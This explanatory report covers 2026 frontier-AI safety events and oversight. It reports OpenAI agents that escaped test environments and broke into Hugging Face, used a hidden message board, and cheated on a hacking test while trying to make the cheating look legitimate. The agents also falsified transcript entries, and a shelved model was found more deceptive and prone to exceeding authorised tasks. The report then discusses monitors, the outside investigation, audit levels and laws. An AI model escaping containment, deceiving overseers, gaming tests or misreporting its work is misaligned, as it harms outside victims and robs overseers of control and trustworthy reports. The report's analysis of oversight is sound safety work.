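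After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on its latest models for two weeks. It said that the breach and preliminary evidence about Astra had made stronger safeguards more urgent. It used the pause to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

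The improvements did not stop a model in training from sending queries to a public chatbot on 20 September. The model was working on a search task with a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the network filters. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out more red-teaming. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this.

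OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI had moved the work to offline environments and set its strongest models to attack them. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that these models had found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. By November, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

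During the second pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The newspaper reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. Ray (2026) reports the company's confirmation in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

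It is unclear how much these decisions reveal about motives. The two training pauses came when reporters, regulators and customers were watching OpenAI closely, and continuing as normal might have hurt it more than stopping. The company also chose when each pause ended, and it began training its more powerful model only ten days after announcing the first pause.

The shelved model is better evidence. Outsiders had not seen the test results, the launch was only weeks away and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. A less careful company could have called the results acceptable. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for caution, because customers do not want an agent that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions. But people at OpenAI had set a standard, tested the model against it and accepted the result, which Thiokol's managers failed to do the night before the Challenger launch.

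### Why some promises held

Cost explains much of which promises companies kept. Anthropic said it kept the safeguards it could maintain by itself and gave up the others because it could not. But cost does not explain why half the companies in the White House study showed no sign of a cheap reward scheme, or why OpenAI accepted a large continuing cost for monitoring after apparently giving Superalignment far less than a fifth of its chips. The benefit to the company probably matters as much as the cost. Monitoring allowed OpenAI to resume training its most valuable models, whereas Superalignment's research might not have helped any product for years.

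Precision seems to affect how a promise fails more than whether it fails. Anthropic's promise to pause was clear enough that the company had to withdraw it in public and give reasons, which critics could dispute. OpenAI never had to withdraw the 20% pledge, because nobody could prove what it meant. Nobody could prove what the Critical threshold meant either, since both sides could point to the text.

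The effect of visibility is harder to judge, because OpenAI disclosed the September escape and the shelved model's poor results when it could have kept quiet. Still, the promise that failed most badly was about the allocation of chips, which only insiders could see. There are too few cases, and cost, precision and visibility change together too often, to tell how much each contributed. OpenAI's pauses were all short, and the company decided when they ended. None of these cases shows a company keeping a promise with a large, open-ended cost.

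Both companies now argue that no developer can keep such a promise alone. In February, Anthropic gave this as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. By December, OpenAI was proposing common limits, under which every developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before building more capable AI. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's argument that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. The proposal does not yet specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass the check.

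## OpenAI's July 2026 security incident and its outside investigation

If developers ever agree on limits of the kind OpenAI proposes, outsiders will have to find out what each developer did. OpenAI's own security incident shows how hard that can be. In July 2026, AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) left OpenAI's test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. As part of its safety work, OpenAI was measuring how well new models could hack, so that it could decide which safeguards they needed. Staff had turned some safeguards off to get an accurate measurement. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted an attack, but several people there had seen signs of trouble in the weeks before.

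### Six weeks of warnings

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
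| 5 to 7 July | An internal service had crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | They closed the known holes and rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 to 21 July | A new alert led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | They stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

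The agents reached the internet again within about a day of the restart, and the main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI took another week to discover that its own agents were responsible.

The people who handled the 27 June alert had worked out that agents were using an internal service both to leave each other messages and to move through the network. OpenAI's account does not give the reasons for letting the test continue. Perhaps an alert about hacking looked like a sign that the hacking test was working. Outsiders also don't know how many similar alerts the same staff had seen come to nothing, so the decision may look worse now than it did then.

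The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then agents had taken control of a company system. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board, which the on-call staff had known about for eight days and another team for more than a month. The leaders treated the outage as an ordinary security breach, fixed the flaw they had found and reported it to the software's maker. By OpenAI's account, they did not yet understand what the agents' behaviour meant for keeping the models contained.

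OpenAI disclosed its role within a day or so of making the connection with Hugging Face. That role might not have stayed secret for long anyway, since Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the disclosure was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

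OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave critics some grounds for that view. Three days after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that he had called the incident "indicative of just the moment that we're in" and had said it showed how good the models were at cybersecurity. In a separate article, Fortune (2026) reported that he avoided journalists' questions about the details because the company was still investigating. OpenAI published its findings five weeks after the disclosure.

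### What employees said about release dates

Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during these tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the employees said that no extra security measures followed.

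*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) summarises the rest of the Times story in Chinese. Current employees and outside security researchers described the exchange as typical of a company that did not put security first. Several of the researchers had found ways to read staff messages, source code and ChatGPT users' conversations, and said OpenAI had not taken their reports seriously at first. Employees said that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most everyday security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved.

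An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts immediately on flaws that researchers report. He added that the company had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve faster.

The Times' reporters saw the emails, so the two employees almost certainly gave a warning. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' word. It is also unclear whether the tests they complained about included the hacking test that went wrong. Still, their warning was specific, and OpenAI later admitted to the same kind of gap.

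### How OpenAI explained its failures

OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that this software covered many training runs and most internal coding work but did not run on the tests in question. OpenAI also acknowledges weaknesses in how staff responded to early signs and passed them on. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the post accepts slightly more blame by saying that they "should have".

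OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company had studied this incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Engineers who know what went wrong can usually design an alarm that would have caught it, so the next incident will be a fairer test of the monitoring.

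An earlier alarm would not necessarily have stopped the attack either, since people received the alarm on 27 June and let the test continue. A new rule for the most severe alerts is more promising. It says the staff on duty should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger was not ready to fly. The rule would have stopped the test on 27 June only if that alert had counted as among the most severe, and in August OpenAI was still deciding which kinds of behaviour would.

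In *What Happened*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the first investigation alone cost about $7 million in computing, and he considered OpenAI's response expensive and meaningful. He also saw "a stunning cascade of safety and alignment failures". Both judgements are fair. The response is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders took the danger seriously after the attack, but it is little evidence of how they weighed it in June.

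### Was this normalisation of deviance?

In Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster, engineers persuaded themselves to accept a known fault as flights kept returning safely. OpenAI's case was similar in part, because staff saw agents contact each other and use the internet without permission, and the tests continued.

NASA and OpenAI also closed their problems in similar ways. NASA's managers closed the 1983 foam problem once workers had repaired the shuttle's tiles. OpenAI's responders repaired the damaged service and restarted the tests without finding out why agents kept trying to escape. Labels may have contributed in both cases, since Columbia's managers saw the foam strike as a maintenance matter and OpenAI's responders saw the July outage as a security matter. OpenAI now accepts in its technical report that agents' behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of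 safety and security incidents.

The industry was already familiar with this kind of misbehaviour. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of these agents had escaped from test environments. Fortune (2026) reported that the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had also escaped during other tests without reaching another company, though OpenAI did not say when. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called it an "open secret" that AI developers had long expected an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

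However, the public record lacks evidence for the central part of Vaughan's explanation. NASA's engineers left years of written arguments for flying with damaged O-rings, but nobody has published a document in which OpenAI's staff argue that escapes were tolerable, or that earlier harmless ones showed the next would be harmless too. Without knowing the staff's reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the advice on 27 June reflected a habit or a single misjudgement. The employees' emails are evidence of production pressure, but nothing public connects that pressure to the advice or to the restart on 7 July.

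NASA lived with damaged O-rings for more than four years and with falling foam for more than twenty, whereas the known warnings at OpenAI cover about six weeks. Those warnings also seem to have reached different people each time, so no single group had long to get used to them. Repairs were riskier to rely on at OpenAI because its agents, unlike an O-ring, could look for a way around them. The agents found a new way out almost as soon as staff had closed the old one.

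On this evidence, the incident resembles the last days of Columbia more than the long drift before Challenger. Some people had seen a danger, and those with authority either did not hear about it or did not grasp it. An outside investigator might be expected to ask for interviews with the staff on duty in June and for their messages from the time, which could show whether there was also a longer drift.

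### The terms of the outside inquiry

OpenAI brought in several outsiders after the attack. CrowdStrike, a security company, worked with OpenAI's lawyers and checked the main findings. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, carried out an inquiry and published their own report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the same day as OpenAI's. It describes the terms of the inquiry in unusual detail.

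The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no fee, which is its usual policy, but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry could cover, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions:

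1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

METR had listed questions much like the first six in an earlier proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. None of the questions is about OpenAI's staff. The team's observation in May came before the period the investigation covered. The alert on 27 June fell within that period, but the on-call decision was not one of the agreed topics. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. Outsiders therefore know about the warnings only from OpenAI and from employees who talked to reporters.

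OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented on drafts. METR states on the first page that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers can't verify this, though METR would damage its reputation if the statement were false.

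### What the investigators could check

The investigators checked whether the transcripts OpenAI gave them were complete. On the first visit they received about 80 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought, then about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. They also had a copy of the messages that agents had sent each other, so they picked messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the author of only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face.

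They told OpenAI in a draft that this limited what they could conclude. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact step where an agent had written them.

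This was similar to a back-check in Gujarat because it tested one record against another, but it was weaker in that OpenAI supplied both records. The investigators could not search the company's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had locked away from its own researchers too. They could not force OpenAI to hand over the missing transcripts, but they could tell the public that the evidence was incomplete, which probably gave OpenAI a reason to supply more.

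Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and taking the agents' side too readily. METR says it could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators, though they noticed no case of this. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though as far as the investigators could tell, they did so only in small experiments.

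The inquiry still improved the public account. OpenAI first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face for data that would help them cheat on the test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's post of the same day gives a similar account, but its technical report still describes the agents as looking for solutions. The difference matters for prevention because an agent that tries to fool its examiner is harder to test than one that looks up answers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's report contained no code and omitted the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents.

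### Was the inquiry independent?

METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigation. In its report, METR thanked OpenAI for providing unredacted transcripts, helping to analyse them quickly and making nine researchers available for conversations during a busy period. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and extended it twice. Few companies have let outsiders examine a failure so closely while still investigating it themselves.

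Critics objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. They did not direct their complaints at the investigators. One critic wanted a neutral body to have the same access as air-accident investigators and full control over what it publishes. The critic argued that if companies refused such inquiries, governments should consider requiring them by law after serious incidents.

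Whether the inquiry was independent depends on the question. It is good evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, because the investigators tested their material and wrote openly about its gaps, but it offers almost no evidence about how well OpenAI was run. A reader told only that "independent researchers investigated the incident" could easily assume that someone had examined the company's decisions.

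The investigators felt some pressure even on the agents' behaviour. In a footnote, they say they were "consciously aware" that they might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. METR takes no fee, but it still has a conflict of interest because, like other AI evaluators, it depends on developers for access and could lose future work if it writes a harsh report. Few auditors admit to this, and the footnote makes the rest of METR's report more believable.

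Investigators also need employees who feel free to talk. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, who allege that it punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and told NPR that the three had mishandled sensitive information (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

### What air-accident investigators can do

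The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency independent of both the airlines and the aviation regulator, investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and does not need an invitation to do so.

| | METR and Redwood's inquiry | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| What starts an investigation? | An agreement with OpenAI | Federal law |
| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on the questions | The NTSB |
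| What evidence can investigators get? | What OpenAI chose to supply | They can enter the site, inspect records and equipment, and subpoena documents and witnesses |
| Who controls the report? | METR wrote it, but OpenAI could remove non-public information | The NTSB, within legal limits on matters such as trade secrets |
| What about remedies? | Out of scope | The NTSB makes recommendations, and the transportation secretary must reply but can refuse |

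The NTSB also relies on the companies it investigates, because they know their own machines best. Manufacturers and airlines can contribute technical staff to an investigation, but the NTSB sets the terms. In June 2024, after Boeing gave reporters information about the door-plug investigation without permission, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the information investigators were gathering. METR, by contrast, could lose its access if it displeased OpenAI.

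Two other laws help air-accident investigators. The first requires airliners to carry recorders built to survive a crash, so the evidence usually exists. OpenAI's transcripts, by contrast, did not show when each action took place, so the investigators had to estimate the times. The second, a US law, bars the NTSB's conclusions from lawsuits for damages, which gives companies and their staff less reason to fear an honest finding.

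State prosecutors can force OpenAI to hand over evidence about the July attack. In August Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. These inquiries might reveal the reasons for the decision on 27 June. But prosecutors look for violations of the law, and people who fear a penalty tend to say as little as possible.

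Aviation-style investigations are slow. The NTSB took 17 months to reach its conclusions about the door plug. METR and Redwood published theirs about five weeks after the disclosure, while OpenAI was still redesigning its safeguards. A developer would probably replace an AI model several times during a 17-month inquiry into it. A good system might need a quick report followed by a slower one backed by legal powers.

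METR had proposed something similar, without the legal powers, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the plan, under which developers would record every incident in which agents seriously misbehave and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. They could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fixes dealt with the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one could first establish the basic facts.

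By that standard, the August inquiry was only a first stage. It did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. METR's plan would fill those gaps, but only if companies voluntarily agreed to it. The plan focuses mainly on why agents misbehave, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board learned as much from studying NASA's management as from studying the foam. Investigators could follow METR's plan closely and still not ask why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June.

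## Audit promises and audit laws for AI companies

METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI only after an attack, and only within limits OpenAI had agreed to. Regular audits could examine a developer's decisions before anything went wrong. In 2026 six large technology companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors, and Illinois passed a law that will require audits from 2028. What outsiders can learn from such an audit depends mostly on what the auditor can see and who chose the auditor.

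Miles Brundage and colleagues set out the fullest plan for these audits in January 2026. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. He had more than 40 co-authors, several of whom work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems and could gain work if audits became standard.

### Why audit the company and not only its models

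An audit can be right about the model it covered and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

- A developer runs many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The auditor may see only the best behaved.
- The system can change after the audit, for example when engineers relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool.
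- Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it as one component of an agent that works through many steps.
- A company can defend its public product well and its model weights badly.

OpenAI's July incident involved at least two of these problems. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and staff had turned off some safeguards for the test. An auditor who examined only the products on sale would have missed both.

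Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to study three parts of a company together. The first is its models and the software around them. The second is its chips, including records of what the company uses them for, because a gap in those records could point to an undisclosed training run. (Such records would also have shown outsiders how much computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team got.) The third is governance, which covers who approves a release, how staff handle incidents and whether people routinely cut corners. The auditor needs to know who wrote a document, and under what pressure, to judge how far to trust it.

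If an audit covers governance, two auditors could interview the same staff and reach different views of a company's safety culture. But leaving governance out would probably be worse, as the expert panel's interviews at Boeing suggest.

### Four levels of assurance

An assurance level is a grade for how much confidence an audit supports, given the auditor's access and how much the auditor relies on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels, though their cost estimates are very rough.

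| Level | Time and access | What a good result supports | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions of a system, switch off some filters and see a few internal documents | There is no glaring problem in that system | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
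| 2, moderate | Months. The auditor also gets samples of logs, records of chip use and decisions, and interviews across departments | The company followed its procedures in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years. The auditor has full access to every model and can examine any decision | No large training run went undisclosed | Tampered monitoring, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
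| 4, very high | Continuous. The auditor also has tamper-evident records and can inspect buildings at short notice | The company is complying, even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that leading experts do not know about | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1 the auditor mostly takes the company's written statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Some other professions would not call this an audit, but Brundage and colleagues include it because it is better evidence than a company's assessment of itself, and some outside tests of AI models had already reached this level.

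At level 2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. For example, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. These checks can reveal that the company was sloppy or published only its best results. But the auditor still assumes that the company isn't lying and that the sample is representative. Suppose a company has 40 versions of its models and skipped a safety check on two of them. An auditor who examines eight versions chosen at random has only about a 36% chance of including at least one of those two. If the company chooses the eight, the chance could be zero.

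At level 3, the auditor would rarely have to rely on the company's word, because it could examine any system or decision and monitoring would continue between visits. It would still have to assume the monitoring equipment worked. At level 4, the auditor would assume that a rich and determined company might be cheating. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and suggest that it could one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with a safety agreement. The methods would include taking chips apart to look for tampering and paying insiders who reported hidden computing power.

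The plan makes level 1 the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 were not feasible when the plan came out, partly because nobody has a reliable way to account for everything a company's chips are doing. Security is another obstacle, since an auditor with full access could leak a model or have it stolen. One promising solution is a sealed computing environment that protects both sides' secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Level 3 also requires an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself and funding that does not come from the company, and neither is in place. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

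An audit at any level can also go out of date, because developers change their models often. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They suggest examining governance once or twice a year, reviewing each big release or serious incident as it happens, and monitoring fast-changing software automatically. Auditors do not yet agree on how large a change should cancel a conclusion.

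### Keeping the auditor independent

Under the plan, a lead auditor could own no shares in the company, and anyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. Banning all shareholders from the team might leave too few auditors, because many people with the right skills hold shares in AI companies. People moving between a developer and its auditor would have to wait before starting work. Audit firms would keep auditing separate from consulting, which Arthur Andersen did not do at Enron. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for lenient terms. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw the least favourable conclusion.

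Under the plan, audit firms should also avoid depending heavily on one client. Other professions often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. That cap would be hard to meet in an industry with so few large developers. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord, for equal fees, would get nearly 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that AI may need a higher cap, which would let auditors depend more on each client.

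Most of these rules would still let the developer choose and pay its auditor. This is worrying because false reports in the Gujarat experiment fell sharply once factories could no longer choose their auditors, though other things changed at the same time. Brundage and colleagues agree that disclosure and fixed fees are not enough, and they wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. Their strictest rule, that someone other than the company must pay, applies only to audits at level 3 and above, which nobody can yet carry out.

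### What an internal audit team can do

Large companies, especially banks, often divide responsibility for risk among three groups, an arrangement called the three lines model. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, applied it to AI in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2023). In an AI company, the first line would be the people who build and release models, and they would be responsible for the risks they create. The second line would be risk, safety and compliance specialists who advise the builders and challenge them. The third line would be internal auditors, who would check whether everyone else's precautions worked and report to the board, so that an executive could not easily suppress their findings.

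OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to the second line, since it can only advise. An internal auditor would instead check, for example, whether leaders followed the group's advice and whether the monitoring software covered every dangerous test. Before the July attack, an auditor who could report directly to the board might have warned it that the software did not cover the hacking tests, but only if someone had thought to check.

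Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) argues that an internal audit team could find weak precautions, give directors a more accurate picture of risk and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. It also acknowledges that senior managers can gain influence over the team, that its auditors may lack the skill to find the real problems, and that a board can take false comfort from having one. There is little direct evidence on how well internal audit works, even in older industries.

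An internal audit team has one real advantage over outsiders. Its members are at the company all year, so they know which records are unreliable and whom to ask. Outside auditors can save time by using the team's work, as long as they check some of it. But internal auditors depend on the company for their pay and careers, as NASA's safety staff and Boeing's delegated reviewers depended on their employers, and they are exposed to the same assumptions as their colleagues. Even if a team were honest, outsiders would have no way to know. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues do not count internal audit as independent, however separate it is from the product teams. An outside auditor with several clients can also compare them and notice when one is unusually careless.

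### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with President Trump. Later lists of the signatories have SpaceX in place of xAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and empower an internal team to make sure this monitoring works. It is also to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive everyone's reports.

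These layers closely resemble the three lines model with an outside auditor added. The route to the board is a strength that Boeing lacked before the 737 MAX crashes. But the outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and a control can work as intended without being adequate. OpenAI's monitoring software might have passed this assessment in June 2026, because the company had not set it up to cover the hacking tests. Under the plan by Brundage and colleagues, an auditor would also compare the company's practices with outside standards.

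The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed some with the government's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They have set no date for the auditors to finish.

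The timing limits what a board committee can learn from its first review. A company that meets both deadlines exactly will hire its auditor a month before it must have standards to audit against. The committee will meet a month after the hiring, which is barely enough time for a level 1 audit and too little for level 2. It could easily have only promises and plans to review, with no audit result. Later meetings might be more useful, but the companies have not committed to dates for them.

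A company that misses a deadline faces no formal penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out that the companies also don't have to publish what their auditors find. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into models this complex. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

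There is still a reasonable case for the accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards an industry standard, while noting that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Mark Zuckerberg called it a start. Voluntary audits could also train auditors and show which methods work before lawmakers write detailed rules. Brundage and colleagues think early practices like these can influence what later laws require. A company that has already been audited will also find it harder to tell legislators that audits are impossible.

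By these standards the accord is more precise than the 2023 White House commitments, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. It is much harder to find out whether the auditor saw anything important. A company could keep its promise with a short level 1 review of one product or a long level 2 audit of the whole organisation, and the public might not learn which.

### The auditors' own objections

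Some of the sharpest criticism of the accord comes from people who sell audits. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the accredited AI assurance firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess an AI company, what independence requires or how to handle a conflict of interest. She gives the example of an evaluator who helped design a company's controls, agrees to examine only some of them and then reports that they work. Customers could mistake that narrow result for a general endorsement.

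Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, clear methods, disclosure of conflicts and outside review of the auditors' work. She also wants reports to state what the auditor left out. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

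Both firms stand to gain from such rules. Strict qualification requirements favour firms that already meet them, and Desai concedes that assurance could become too expensive for smaller developers. Her proposed remedies would also let companies choose and pay firms like hers. The diagnosis may still be right, because buyers who can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one have little reason to pay for the thorough one, and Gujarat's old audit market had much the same problem.

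Desai describes a new AI service offered jointly by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and the AI Underwriting Company, two of whose employees were among Brundage's co-authors. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. The quarterly schedule suits fast-changing software, but a customer who wants to know whether an agent is reliable is asking a narrower question than whether its developer could lose control of a model in training.

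### What the law requires

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audit duty begins a year later. Every year from then on, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Act also regulates the auditor's access and how the results are reported, kept and published.

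The rest of the Act follows the laws in California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template with similar definitions and thresholds. Large developers publish a safety framework, report on new models before releasing them and tell the state about serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days for most incident reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Neither law requires an outside audit. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it.

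Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move from companies describing their own safety work to outsiders verifying it. That description is fair, but the Act tells each developer to write its own safety framework and carry it out, so an auditor will partly be checking a company against its own rules. If a framework is vague, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the company broke it. OpenAI's critics had this problem when they argued that its models had reached the Critical level.

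The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. Brundage estimates that a level 2 audit would cost at least $1 million, so a developer that skipped its first audit might save about as much as it risked in fines, not counting embarrassment or further violations. Most large developers will probably comply anyway, but the fine alone gives them little reason to buy a deep audit if a shallow one would satisfy the law.

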